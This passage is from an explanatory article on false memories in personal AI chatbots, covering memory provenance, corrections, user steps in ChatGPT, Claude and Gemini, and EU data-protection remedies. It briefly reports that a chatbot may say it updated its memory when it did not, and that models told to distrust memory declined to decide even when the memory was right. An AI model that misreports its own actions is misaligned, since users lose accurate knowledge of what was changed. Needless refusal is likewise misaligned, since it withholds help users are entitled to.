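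Implied changes are much harder to handle. If a user changes employers, her stored commute time is probably wrong, though she never mentioned commuting. *MEME* (2026) found that no memory system it evaluated could handle such cases with its default settings. Most had stored both the change and the rule connecting the two facts, but failed to retrieve the change or to use it. The biggest improvement came from having a strong model write the new values into memory as soon as the user mentioned the change. This used about 70 times as many tokens as the baseline and solved only part of the problem. *MemDerive* (2026) likewise found that memory systems did worse on derived facts than a plain search of the original records.

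An approach that takes less work is to note, when storing a user's commute time, that it depends on her home and workplace. When either changes, the system marks the commute time as doubtful, so it can stop stating the old time even before it has the new one.

### From entry to answer

Before the chatbot uses an entry, software should check the entry's dates and whose life it describes. Joshi cuts a fact's ranking score to 5 percent of its value if the question is about a different person. That would push "brother is a nurse" far down the list when the user asks for an exercise plan for herself.

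The chatbot can run a second check on its draft answer. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes an auditing step that lists the assumptions behind a draft and marks each as valid, stale or unknown. For example, the advice "train before your shift" rests on the assumption that the user works shifts. If no current memory entry supports that, the chatbot can remove the line or ask what hours she works.

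A chatbot should word what it remembers about a user as strongly as the evidence allows. It can state something the user said recently as plain fact, but it should give the date of an older statement ("In March you said you were training for a marathon") and the source of hearsay ("You mentioned that your sister thinks you're lactose intolerant").

Adding a warning label to a flat statement is a poor substitute for keeping the doubt expressed in the original sentence. In the access-rights tests in *Manufactured Confidence*, a simple store that kept the original sentence preserved the doubt that the memory products Mem0 and LangMem had removed. When the products' entries were labeled "unverified", five models still granted 20 to 54 percent of the requests, compared with 72 percent for the Mem0 entries without a label. An instruction to distrust the memory stopped the wrong decisions, but the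 models then declined to decide even when the memory was right.

A memory entry has to express doubt in its sentence as well as in a labeled field, even though the earlier finding was that doubt survives better in the field. Software can read the field and block an entry, but the model that writes the answer responds mostly to the sentence.

A second source did work in those tests. When three of the models could compare the memory with a reliable directory, they made every decision correctly. A personal chatbot rarely has a directory of facts about its user, but it can ask her, or check her calendar if she has connected one. It shouldn't rely on a single stored entry for anything consequential.

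When nothing supports a claim about the user, the chatbot should say "I have no record of that." *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice assistant for people who need help remembering, explains why this matters more for personal memories than for general knowledge. A user can look up a doubtful historical date but not what someone said in her kitchen, and she has the assistant because her own memory needs support. *REMORA* therefore measures whether the assistant refuses correctly as well as whether it answers correctly.

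*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that counts a claim as a fact only if it links to supporting text. The system instructs the model to reply "insufficient evidence" when the facts don't cover the question. On BEAM-100K, a benchmark with 20 long dialogues, it scored only 37.5 out of 100 for declining unanswerable questions, though five other memory systems scored between 5 and 25. The result also depends on the model, since three smaller ones scored 10 to 17.5 with the same memory.

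When a fact isn't in memory, the chatbot should search the original messages, because the check at storage will have rejected some true facts. If the search finds nothing, the chatbot should say "I have no record of that" rather than "You never told me that," since the user may have said it in a temporary chat or in one she has since deleted.

### One entry through a correction

Even a system with all these checks will store some falsehoods. Suppose the accountant's brother borrows her phone in March and types his question about sleep himself: "I'm a nurse on nights. How can I sleep better during the day?" The message is in her account and in the first person, and it fully supports the entry. In November, the chatbot plans her workouts around night shifts, and she replies, "I'm an accountant. That question was my brother's."

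| Field | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 417, version 1 | 417, version 2 |
| Claim | User works night shifts as a nurse | Same text, no longer in use |
| Status | Stated | Withdrawn, never true of the user |
| Source | March 3, 2026, chat "Sleeping by day", message 1, from the user's account | Also November 14, 2026, chat "Exercise plan", message 2 |
| Exact words | "I'm a nurse on nights. How can I sleep better during the day?" | Also "I'm an accountant. That question was my brother's." |
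| Held in the world | From March 3 at the latest, no end date | Never |
| System relied on it | Since March 3 | March 3 to November 14 |
| Support check | Passed | Passed, but the writer was someone else |
| Next review | March 3, 2027 | None |
| Used to write | Profile summary, exercise plan | Both withdrawn until rebuilt |
| Replaced by | Nothing | Entry 982, "User is an accountant"; entry 983, "User's brother is a nurse on nights" |

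The "Used to write" line makes a full repair possible. By November, the profile summary might say that she likes to train in the late afternoon, which the system inferred from the night shifts. Deleting entry 417 or removing the word "nurse" from the summary would leave that claim in place.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sets out a safe order for the repair. The system first withdraws the wrong entry and everything derived from it. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence and puts back only the replacements that pass a check. In the accountant's case, it would write a new summary from her other entries instead of editing the old one. The new plan would need her working hours, which the correction doesn't give, so the chatbot should ask for them rather than assume she works nine to five.

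Actions based on a withdrawn entry need to be repaired separately. Li and colleagues' design undoes such an action if possible, and otherwise logs that it has already had an effect outside the system. If the chatbot had put the workouts in her calendar, it should remove them and tell her.

Ordinary memory systems leave much of this undone. Zhao and colleagues corrected source items in ToolBench, a collection of records of AI models using software tools, and counted how many of the affected items remained available. Mem0 left 80.2 percent available, and Zep, another memory system for developers, left 76.5 percent. Their own method left none, because it withdraws every affected item before restoring any, provided that the system has recorded every link. But it could rebuild and restore only 45 percent of the items that seemed repairable, and 33 percent on a second benchmark that includes user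 preferences. A thorough correction can therefore remove a good deal of true information from a chatbot's memory.

Models also make new mistakes when rebuilding. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates detecting a change from repairing its consequences. In one example, the user defines "important contacts" as people with a certain number of recent meetings. After the user changed such definitions, a memory that never detected the changes had 7.5 percent of the affected values right, while one that detected nearly every change and had a model work the values out again had 6.7 percent right. Across four open models, the models got at most 25 percent of these values right, while exact calculation by software got at least 91 percent. Much of the gap closed when the model wrote a small program and the system ran it on the records. The system should therefore use code for anything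 it can compute, such as an age or a count.

The system should also mark the brother's message as not being about the user. The message is still in her history, and a background process that rereads old chats could otherwise extract the same false claim again. Afterward, the system can repeat the original request for an exercise plan and check that no trace of the night shifts remains.

### Mem0, Zep and MemOS

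Mem0, Zep and MemOS each implement part of this design. The published version of Mem0 extracts facts from a conversation and compares each one with similar entries in the store. *GASim* (2026) describes how a language model then chooses whether to add the new fact, update an old entry, delete one or do nothing. If the accountant corrected her job, the model would probably change "nurse" to "accountant", and later answers would be right. But according to *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026), overwriting destroys the chain of evidence, so nobody could later see what the system had stored in October or why.

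A graph version of Mem0 stores facts as links between people and things, and marks outdated links as invalid instead of deleting them. Mem0 may have changed since its developers published the design in 2025. Xu and colleagues cite a report on Mem0's public issue tracker about contradictions that pile up when a memory only adds facts, which is the opposite problem to overwriting.

Zep comes closest to the treatment of time described above. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes Zep as having three layers: raw messages, facts extracted from them, and summaries of groups of related facts. Each fact has all four dates. After the accountant's correction, Zep would keep the March message and add an end date to the link between her and nursing.

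It would not necessarily fix other facts that depended on that link. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* calls Zep's mechanism the strongest among the systems it compares, but notes that Zep invalidates one link at a time and doesn't re-examine the facts that depend on it. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) says that Zep ignores time when it retrieves memories. If so, an answer could still draw on an expired fact despite the dates Zep stores. Zep was also harder to audit in the HaluMem tests, because Chen and colleagues found no function that listed the entries it had extracted from a given session.

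MemOS puts the most emphasis on records. It stores each memory in a unit called a MemCube, which *MemOS* (2025), a short paper from May, describes as the content plus a metadata header. A longer paper from July, also called *MemOS* (2025), adds a provenance ID that stays with the memory throughout its life, snapshots of earlier versions, and a searchable log of when the system used each memory. A developer could use that log to find every answer that relied on the nurse entry.

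MemOS keeps good records, but it still showed weak resistance to the assistant's false claims in the HaluMem tests. A provenance ID can show that a claim came from the assistant, but developers still have to write a rule to reject it.

### Jokes, questions and extra data

The brother's message shows the main limit of this approach. A system can establish that someone wrote a sentence, but not that the sentence is true, and Joshi acknowledges this about provenance. People exaggerate, play roles and test the chatbot, and some lie about their age or name to protect their privacy. Li and colleagues trust user input enough to let it skip the test of the model's own confidence, so the system could accept a joke in plain words as fact.

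Storing the messages around a quotation helps the system interpret it, since "I'm basically a vampire" is easier to read correctly after a complaint about insomnia. The system can also exclude chats that begin as fiction. It can reasonably believe most other things users say about themselves. A chatbot that demanded proof of someone's profession before suggesting an exercise plan would be unpleasant to use, and a mistake about the profession would do little harm.

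Asking the user is the best way to resolve doubtful entries, as long as the system doesn't ask too often. Chen and colleagues found that users in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, gave no response to 24.3 percent of the assistant's proposals and accepted 41.3 percent only implicitly, for example by carrying on as if they agreed. In conversations like these, a system that required explicit confirmation would have to ask about roughly two proposals in three, or drop them.

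Most of those proposals don't need a permanent entry, so dropping them is usually fine. For the rest, a simple rule is to ask the user whenever the chance that the entry is wrong, multiplied by the harm the error would do, is greater than the annoyance of being asked. A 5 percent doubt about a peanut allergy justifies a question, but a 40 percent doubt about whether someone likes jazz probably doesn't, because the chatbot can mention a jazz concert and see how the user reacts.

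The hardest conflict to resolve is between checking memories and protecting privacy. To show where each entry came from, a system has to store more personal data, including the user's exact words, the dates, old versions of the entry and details about relatives who never used the product. European law requires personal data to be accurate, but it also limits how much a company may keep.

The design can limit how much personal data the memory keeps. If the product keeps the user's chats anyway, an entry can link to the original message instead of copying it, so that deleting the chat also deletes the evidence. Any entry that depended only on that chat should be deleted too, because the system no longer has evidence for it. Old versions of entries can expire after a set time, such as a year, leaving only the current facts.

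Withdrawn entries need the most thought. A record that the user was once wrongly listed as a nurse is harmless, but if she was wrongly listed as a convicted criminal, she may reasonably want the record gone. The system can then delete the claim and keep only the instruction not to extract facts about her from the message behind it. This removes part of the audit trail, so she would need her own copy if she later wanted to prove what the chatbot had said about her.

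## Correcting a false memory as a user

A user can't delete a memory entry along with everything the system derived from it. She can check her settings, her old chats and the chatbot's answers, but the same false claim may be in several places. In ChatGPT, it can be in the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files in the Library (ChatGPT's file storage) and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI tells users to remove the information from all of these. The custom instructions, which the user writes, are also worth checking.

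### The procedure in ChatGPT

The controls are under Settings > Personalization > Memory, though they vary by plan and region.

1. **Save the evidence.** Copy the false answer and take a screenshot of the "Sources" panel below it, because a shared link to the chat leaves the sources out. Save the memory summary too. The later steps destroy the record of where the claim came from, which the user may need for a formal complaint.
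2. **Find every copy.** Read the summary and open each source under the answer. Since the summary is incomplete, also ask ChatGPT what it remembers about the subject. Willison quotes a prompt that Anthropic wrote for people moving to Claude from another chatbot. It asks for every stored memory, with dates and in the user's own words where possible. The reply is a useful lead, but the model may leave entries out or make some up.
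3. **Correct the text.** Type the correction into the summary's text field, or highlight the wrong passage and correct it there. "I'm an accountant, and my brother is the nurse" is better than "I'm not a nurse", which leaves her job open to another guess.
4. **Delete the entry and its chat.** Delete any matching saved memory, then search the chat history, including archived chats, for the conversation behind it and delete that as well.
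5. **Check files, apps and custom instructions.** Delete or correct a file that contains the claim, and disconnect an app if its content keeps causing the error.
6. **Test in a new chat.** Ask the original question again, word for word, with memory on.

It is best to do steps 3 to 5 in one sitting, because ChatGPT rebuilds what it remembers about the user in the background and could restore the error from a source she hasn't reached yet.

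Each control does less than its name might suggest, according to OpenAI's help page:

| Control | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Don't mention this again | Reduces future references to the information | The original chat, file or email |
| Delete a saved memory | Stops ChatGPT from using that entry to personalize answers | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
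| Delete a chat | Removes the conversation | Any separate saved memory made from it |
| Turn off "Reference chat history" | Schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Delete and turn off memory | Erases what the summary shows and switches the whole feature off | Past chats |
| Disconnect an app | Prevents future access to the app | Past chats that already used its content |

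"Don't mention this again" suits a true fact that the user doesn't want to hear about. OpenAI's example is a user who asks ChatGPT not to bring up Stan again. It is the wrong control for a false memory, because ChatGPT might stop mentioning the accountant's nonexistent night shifts but still schedule her workouts around them, and she would no longer see the sentence that revealed the mistake.

OpenAI says it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for 30 days for safety and debugging, but that deleting a saved memory stops its use in future personalization. If an error returns, the log is therefore probably not the cause. More likely, the user missed another source of the error. The log matters more to someone who objects to the company holding the claim at all.

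Turning memory off doesn't correct a false memory. According to an OpenAI help article on the older controls, turning off saved memory doesn't delete anything already remembered. If the user turns memory back on, ChatGPT may form new memories from any chats still in her history. OpenAI also makes limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, and the memory settings don't control this use.

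A user who wants to keep a correction in her exact words can also put it in the custom instructions. The memory summary is less suitable because ChatGPT keeps revising it. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user says they used the old list as a "lightweight configuration layer" and calls the change very disruptive.

### How a missed source brings the error back

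Android Authority's *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* (2026) describes a false memory that came from a game. The writer had run a stock market simulation with a chatbot and made clear that it was just for fun. Almost six months later, while planning real investments, he asked a related question. The chatbot referred to one of the pretend stocks as his and told him how much it had gained.

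A hypothetical version of this case shows how hard such an error can be to remove. In March, a ChatGPT user pretends to put $5,000 into a company's shares and uploads a spreadsheet to track them. In September, she asks how to invest her actual savings of $15,000, with a quarter of the total in shares. ChatGPT counts the pretend shares as real, so it tells her that she already has $5,000 of $20,000 in shares and has reached her target. She owns no shares and would need to buy $3,750 worth to reach it.

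She corrects the memory summary and deletes the March chat. In a new chat, ChatGPT gives the right figure, so she assumes the problem is solved. Three weeks later, she asks about her taxes, and ChatGPT reminds her to consider the gain on her shares. The spreadsheet is still in her Library, with a purchase date, a price and a current value.

Deleting the chat made this error harder to avoid, because the chat contained the only statement that the investment was a game, and the spreadsheet looks like a record of a real purchase. She should have deleted the spreadsheet too, or renamed it "pretend portfolio" and added a line explaining what it was. The September chat also needs attention, because it contains ChatGPT's false claim that she already owned the shares.

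A temporary chat that she didn't save would have prevented most of this, and Android Authority recommends that kind of chat for casual experiments.

### Claude

Claude users have fewer places to check. A user can open a topic under Settings > Memory and edit or delete it. She can also tell Claude in a chat what to change or forget, and Anthropic says the update applies from the next conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who corrects a company's old name in one file so that Claude uses the right name in every later conversation. The example is Anthropic's description of the design, not a test result. If two topics contain the same mistake, the user presumably has to fix both.

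Deleting an old chat doesn't remove the memory entries Claude made from it. In the legacy version, which some business customers still have, deleting a chat removes its contents from the memory summary within 24 hours, so advice written for that version will mislead most users today.

Editing a topic in Claude's memory leaves old chats in place, and on paid plans Claude can search them. If one contains the false claim, Claude may find it and repeat it. The user can delete that chat or turn off chat search. Each project also has its own memory, so an error that appears only in one project should be corrected there.

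Users who turn off Claude's memory can either pause or reset it. Pausing keeps all the entries, and Claude uses them again when the user resumes memory. Resetting permanently deletes everything, including the memories of all projects, so it is rarely worth doing to correct a single error, such as a wrong job title.

### Gemini

Gemini's Memory summary is under Settings > Personal Intelligence. The user can edit the text directly with the pen icon or describe the change in the "Add or remove details" box. HelenTech's *Gemini アプリに「メモリーの要約」が追加* reports that Gemini may ask a question if the instruction is unclear, and that a "memory history" shows when each item was added or changed. These dates help trace an error, so the user should copy them before editing.

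Google officially limits the feature to adults in the United States who have a paid AI plan and use Gemini in English. Keverenge found that it also worked on a free account outside the country, though only in a browser.

If the information came from a connected app, Google tells users to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app. Doing only one may not work, because Gemini could still find the information in a past chat or read it in the app again. Google's instructions are older than the Memory summary, but they describe the same problem as with the spreadsheet. Gemini may take days to reflect a change or deletion in a connected app.

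Following these instructions fully can remove much more than the false memory. A user who disconnects Gmail over one misread receipt loses everything else the connection offers. Deleting a chat also deletes documents and apps created in it, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. When the source is true and Gemini has only misinterpreted it, as with the concert tickets bought for a brother, it makes more sense to keep the email and add the missing fact to the Memory summary: "I bought those tickets as a present, and I don't listen to metal."

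Before correcting a memory, the user can test whether personalization is causing the error by repeating the question with it off. Gemini has a "Try without personalization" option that regenerates an answer without the user's data. Turning Personal Intelligence off halfway through a chat is a weaker test, because Gemini can still use the earlier part of that chat.

### What a chatbot should do when the user contradicts it

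If a user says she is an accountant and not a nurse, the chatbot should believe her without arguing or asking for proof. She knows her job better than a system that inferred it from her questions, and if she is lying, the usual result is an exercise plan that doesn't suit her. The chatbot should also redo the plan without the night shifts, since an apology alone would leave her with late-afternoon sessions planned around shifts she doesn't work.

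A user's word carries less weight about an earlier chat than about her own life. If she says "I never told you I was a nurse" and the chatbot can find the message, it should show her the message and its date. She may then recognize it as a question her brother typed. The message doesn't prove that she is a nurse, so the chatbot should still accept what she says about her job.

Chatbots should take more care with self-descriptions that would give the user access to something if believed. Age is the clearest case, because a teenager may claim to be an adult to get around restrictions. An adult has little reason to claim to be 13, so the chatbot should add protections as soon as a user says this. Mistaking an adult for a child also does less harm than the reverse, as long as the adult can easily correct it.

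If a user says she is a nurse, the chatbot can use clinical terms and skip the basics. But it shouldn't treat her statement as proof of a license when she asks it to open patient records or write a letter certifying that she is registered. Most of what nurses ask for doesn't depend on a license, so this caution usually wouldn't give real nurses worse help. The system can store "says she is a nurse" and check her license only when a request depends on it.

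A correction can also remove a safeguard. Suppose a chatbot has stored that a user is allergic to penicillin, and she writes that she no longer is. She may well be right, because doctors sometimes rule out an old allergy. But a mistake could be serious, so the chatbot should ask whether a doctor has tested her before it drops the warning. If she reports a new allergy, it should accept that at once.

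An apology from the chatbot doesn't prove that the stored memory has changed. The correction is now part of the conversation, so the model can use it for the rest of that chat even if the memory feature has saved nothing. The model may also write "I've updated my memory" when it hasn't. A good reply would say only what the system has confirmed, for example that the chatbot has changed the plan but can't see whether the old entry is gone.

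A notice from the product is better evidence that a correction was saved than the chatbot's reply. ChatGPT tells the user when it saves or updates a "saved memory", and Gemini shows a pop-up after the user makes a change through the text box. The ChatGPT notice is about saved memories, so users of its newer system can check a correction by opening the summary and reading the corrected passage. Claude users can open the topic to check.

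### Whether corrections last

Ellis tried deleting a fact from Gemini's memory. She had told Gemini in Afrikaans that she had two cats, and the fact appeared in English in her Memory summary. She then typed "Remove the fact that I have two cats." Afterward, Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it retained the fact that she had made a change concerning cats.

This is encouraging, but it was one fact in one account, and the article doesn't report a later check. The remaining trace is harmless when the fact is about cats, but someone who has removed a false statement about an arrest wouldn't want the chatbot to still have a record that she had edited something about an arrest.

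Other evidence is less favorable. Miranda Bogen found that systems sometimes bring back deleted memories, but her finding dates from July 2025, before ChatGPT and Claude moved to their present designs, so it may not describe them. Android Authority warns that a chatbot can save a user's new religious views and still keep the old ones, then mix the two in its answers. It also warns that a chatbot may switch between an old editing rule and its replacement if the user isn't specific. OpenAI's score of 75.1 percent for staying current doesn't show whether explicit corrections hold, because that test is about the passage of time.

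Users can test their own corrections by repeating the question, as when tracing a claim. After *n* clean answers in a row, the highest share *r* of answers that could still contain the claim, at 95 percent confidence, is:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If one answer after the correction omits the false claim, the claim could still appear in up to 95 percent of answers, at 95 percent confidence. This limit falls to about 26 percent after ten such answers in a row and about 10 percent after 30. Counting before the correction also helps. If the false claim about night shifts appeared in 8 of 10 exercise plans before the correction and in none of 10 afterward, the correction almost certainly had an effect, even though the claim could still turn up occasionally.

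In ChatGPT, the user can run these repeats in temporary chats with personalization on. The user should also ask once in a regular new chat, where the error would matter, and delete that chat if the claim returns. A test on the day of the correction can't detect an error that returns in a later background update, so it is worth testing again after a week, which allows for Gemini's delay of several days, and once more after a month.

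A researcher could test how well corrections work by planting one false memory in each of 200 test accounts. The researcher would correct half of the memories in the settings and half by a message in a chat, and in half of each group would leave one source of the false memory, such as a file, unchanged. Asking the same questions after one, seven and 30 days would show how often each kind of correction fails and how much a missed source contributes. Each of the four groups would have 50 accounts. If the false memory returned in 10 percent of a group's accounts, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, so the study could detect a large difference between groups but not a small one.

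## Demanding correction under European data protection law

Settings let users correct only what the company chooses to show them. In the European Union, users can also demand a correction under the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which covers records they can't see or edit. The law also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and companies based elsewhere must follow it when they offer services to people in any of these countries or the EU.

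A false statement can be personal data. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and a right to correct inaccurate data would be pointless if only true statements counted. If a chatbot tells an accountant that she works night shifts as a nurse, that claim is her personal data even though it is false.

She sends her demand to the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data. This is usually the company that runs the chatbot, but it can be an organization that offers a chatbot built on someone else's model. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), gives the example of a person who types their name into a company's or public office's chatbot and gets false information. The company or office has to deal with the request.

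### What each article gives the user

| Article | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 5(1)(d), accuracy | The company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, even if nobody has asked |
| 5(2), accountability | The company must be able to show that it complies |
| 15, access | A copy of her data, plus the purposes, the recipients and the source of anything she didn't supply herself |
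| 16, rectification | Correction of inaccurate data and completion of incomplete data |
| 17, erasure | Deletion on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing or withdrawn consent |
| 18, restriction | A stop on most uses of disputed data while the company checks them |
| 19, notice | Word of the correction to everyone who received the data, and their names if she asks |
| 12(3), time limit | An answer within one month, or three if the request is complex |
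| 77, 79 and 82 | A complaint to a data protection authority, a court case, and compensation |

If the company receives a request on December 7, 2026, it has to answer by January 7, 2027. It can extend the deadline to March 7, but it must tell her so and explain why by January 7. The request is free unless it is clearly unfounded or excessive.

Article 17 doesn't list inaccuracy as a ground for erasure. A user who wants a false statement deleted rather than corrected can rely on the accuracy principle, which mentions both remedies, or argue that keeping data known to be false is unlawful processing.

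The company doesn't have to notify recipients if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, according to ISW Legal's *Article 19 Notification obligation*. Recipients of a memory entry might include a connected app, and recipients of an invented claim could include other users who got the same answer. The Austrian privacy group noyb asked for such users to be notified in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint.

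The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service that people can get compensation for a GDPR violation only if it caused them actual damage, though the damage doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. The accountant would probably get no compensation for an exercise plan set for the wrong time of day, but someone who lost a job over an invented conviction would have a much stronger case.

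### Accuracy depends on the purpose

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his script. In 2017, the Court of Justice held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. It also held that he couldn't use the right to rectification to correct wrong answers afterward, because the script was meant to show what he knew on the day of the exam, including his mistakes. But if the examiners had mixed up two candidates' scripts, the data would have been inaccurate.

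The Court applied the same test in *Deldits* in March 2025. Hungary had granted asylum to a transgender man from Iran but registered him as female. The Court said that if the register was meant to identify him, the entry should reflect the gender he lived in. The authority could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence that the entry was wrong, but it couldn't insist on proof of surgery.

These rulings concern an exam body and a state register, so applying them to chatbots requires some judgment. A chat log is meant to record what people wrote, so the message "I'm a nurse on nights" in the accountant's history is an accurate record, even though her brother typed it. The memory entry made from it is meant to describe her so that the chatbot can tailor its answers, and for that purpose it is false. She can have the entry corrected, but to remove the message she has to delete it or ask for erasure.

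*Deldits* also suggests how much proof a company can ask for. A user's own word should be enough to change a job title that only affects exercise plans. But the company has good reason to want evidence of age from an adult whom ChatGPT has placed in its teen version. It is debatable whether it can reasonably require a selfie or an ID.

### A false memory entry

A memory entry is the easiest of the three places to apply the GDPR, because it is stored text linked to an account. The company can find it, change it and show that it has done so.

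The company's best reply to a correction request is that users can edit their memories themselves, which may be enough if the edit works. But the law requires the company to correct the data, not just to offer a way to edit it, and the user's edits may not reach everything. Jarin and colleagues found that assistants could reproduce more about a user than their memory settings displayed. An access request covers those hidden details, as well as conclusions drawn from the false entry, such as the line in the summary that the accountant likes to train in the late afternoon.

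Under the right to restriction in Article 18, a company may keep storing an entry that a user disputes but may not use it to personalize answers until it has checked the entry's accuracy. It must tell the user before it starts using the entry again.

### A false output and the blocklist

A false claim can remain in the saved chat and reappear in later answers. The company can delete or annotate the saved copy. To prevent repeats, it can block the claim or give the model better information, for example through web search.

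A blocklist is a filter that stops a chatbot from outputting certain information about a person. It checks the user's question or the model's draft for a name or phrase and, if it finds a match, ends or replaces the answer without changing the model's weights. Such filters can be crude. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer, which many people share. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

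noyb's objections to the blocklist come from Max Schrems's dispute with OpenAI about his date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't block the date without also blocking everything else about him. noyb argues that Article 16 entitles people to have correct data, while a filter only gives them silence. It also argues that a company can't hide false information from users and go on processing it internally. And a block that works on certain prompts may fail on others.

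Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes a finding that OpenAI suggests users request erasure when ChatGPT's complexity makes rectification unfeasible. Erasure suits someone whom the chatbot has accused of murder, who presumably just wants the story removed, but Schrems would lose the true information along with the false date.

Blocking is easier to justify for an invention than for a wrong fact. The murder story about Holmen probably had no stored record to correct, and a filter could have stopped it at once. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, lists output filters among the measures a company can take. But the EDPB is describing extra safeguards that help a company justify using personal data in the first place, and it warns against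 confusing these with what the GDPR already requires. The passage doesn't say that a filter counts as rectification.

A name filter would also miss false claims about users that don't name them, such as "Since you work nights as a nurse." Such a filter is a reasonable way to restrict a claim while the company checks it, and it may be the best available remedy for an invented crime. But noyb is right that it is not enough when the user wants the wrong fact replaced with the right one.

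### Whether a likely sentence can be inaccurate

A company could argue that its model produces likely text, not statements of fact, and that a statement can only be inaccurate if its purpose is to be true. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a law firm's summary of a 2024 report by the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, says the taskforce accepted that the purpose of the processing is to train the model, not to provide accurate information. Combined with *Nowak*, this is a serious argument, because a false answer would accurately show what the model generates, just as a wrong exam answer accurately shows what the candidate knew.

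However, training isn't the only purpose. People ask chatbots factual questions, and companies advertise the answers as useful. Hummel and Varghese, reporting for Reuters, quote the taskforce as saying that users are likely to take ChatGPT's outputs as accurate, including those about individuals. The EDPB's later opinion also mentions "inaccurate (because statistically inferred) personal data" that people can obtain from a model, so the Board doesn't think a statement falls outside data protection law just because it was statistically inferred.

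The better view is that whether a chatbot's output is inaccurate depends on the request. If a chatbot says that a user robbed a bank when she didn't, the output is inaccurate if she asked who she is, but not if she asked for a short story in which she robs one. A screenshot is therefore better evidence if it shows that the user asked a plain factual question.

### Whether a disclaimer is enough

OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT's output may not always be accurate. The warning has some value, because the GDPR requires reasonable steps rather than perfect accuracy, and a warned reader is less likely to believe a false answer. The warning might seem even more adequate for claims about the user, since an accountant who is told she is a nurse already knows the claim is false.

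The EDPB taskforce found transparency measures helpful for avoiding misinterpretation but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). noyb goes further and treats OpenAI's warning as an admission that its model can't comply.

noyb's reading is too strong, since a company can take every reasonable step and still make occasional mistakes. But the taskforce's distinction is sound. A warning tells people how to read the data and doesn't make the data any more accurate. It doesn't tell them which sentence is wrong, and it does nothing about a false memory, which affects the exercise plan whether or not the user believes it. The taskforce's report isn't a binding decision, and Hummel and Varghese describe its findings as a common denominator among the national authorities.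 Still, William Fry notes that OpenAI has the burden of proving that its measures work.

### Whether the weights contain personal data

If the weights contain personal data about a user, she can in principle demand to access it and to have it corrected there. If they don't, her rights cover only what goes into the chatbot and what comes out.

The HmbBfDI, Hamburg's data protection authority, took the second view in July 2024. It argues that a model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", which also occur in other words and mean nothing alone. Training adjusts numbers that represent how these fragments relate to each other across all the texts. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers as personal data because each relates to a particular person. The authority says neither the fragments nor the numbers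 do.

The paper also addresses the objection that models sometimes reproduce training data. A true detail in an output can be a coincidence, and proving otherwise usually takes technical skill, a lot of money and access to the training data. It may also break German law if it involves getting around the model's protections. Under the Court's case law, means of identification that are illegal or take disproportionate effort don't count.

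The EDPB reached a different conclusion in December 2024. It says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that encoding information doesn't stop it from relating to a person. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, is insignificant. Authorities have to decide this case by case, so the EDPB doesn't say that every model contains personal data. Germany's federal data protection commissioner also says that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word (BfDI, 2025).

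*Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a position between these two, arguing that the answer depends on who writes the prompts and who has access to the outputs. The Court of Justice gave this approach some support in September 2025, when it ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same coded data can be personal for one organization and not for another.

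The EDPB has the stronger argument about well-known people. A chatbot without web search can often give a famous politician's date of birth, and nobody has to attack the model to get it. The argument from fragments would also rule out personal data on a hard disk, which stores only ones and zeros but can clearly contain such data. Hamburg answers a similar comparison with encryption by correctly pointing out that no key can restore all the training data from a model, but a user needs only the data about her.

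For most private users, the dispute over whether model weights contain personal data matters less than it seems. If a chatbot invents a conviction for a user, that output is the user's personal data on either view, and even on the EDPB's view the weights may contain no false record of the conviction.

### What a company can do about the weights

noyb asked Norway's authority to order OpenAI to "fine-tune" its model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, in this case questions about him paired with correct answers or with "I don't know". It makes the false answer less likely. But a model that has learned to answer "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" correctly may still tell the old story when someone asks about crimes in Trondheim, and the training may change unrelated answers. The HmbBfDI says that nobody can adjust particular weights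 without putting the whole model's performance at risk.

The EDPB suggests that companies let people report that a model has memorized their data and explain how to reproduce the problem. Companies can then test "unlearning" techniques, which try to make a model forget something. The EDPB also mentions methods applied after training that "attempt to remove or suppress" personal data. None of these methods guarantees a correction.

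The ChatGPT taskforce wrote that companies can't use technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. But the regulation's accuracy principle requires only reasonable steps, and retraining a large model to fix one date of birth would hardly be reasonable. A fair compromise would be for the company to block the false output now, supply the correct fact through search or the model's instructions, and include the correction when it trains its next model. A company that only blocks the output should have to explain why the other steps aren't feasible.

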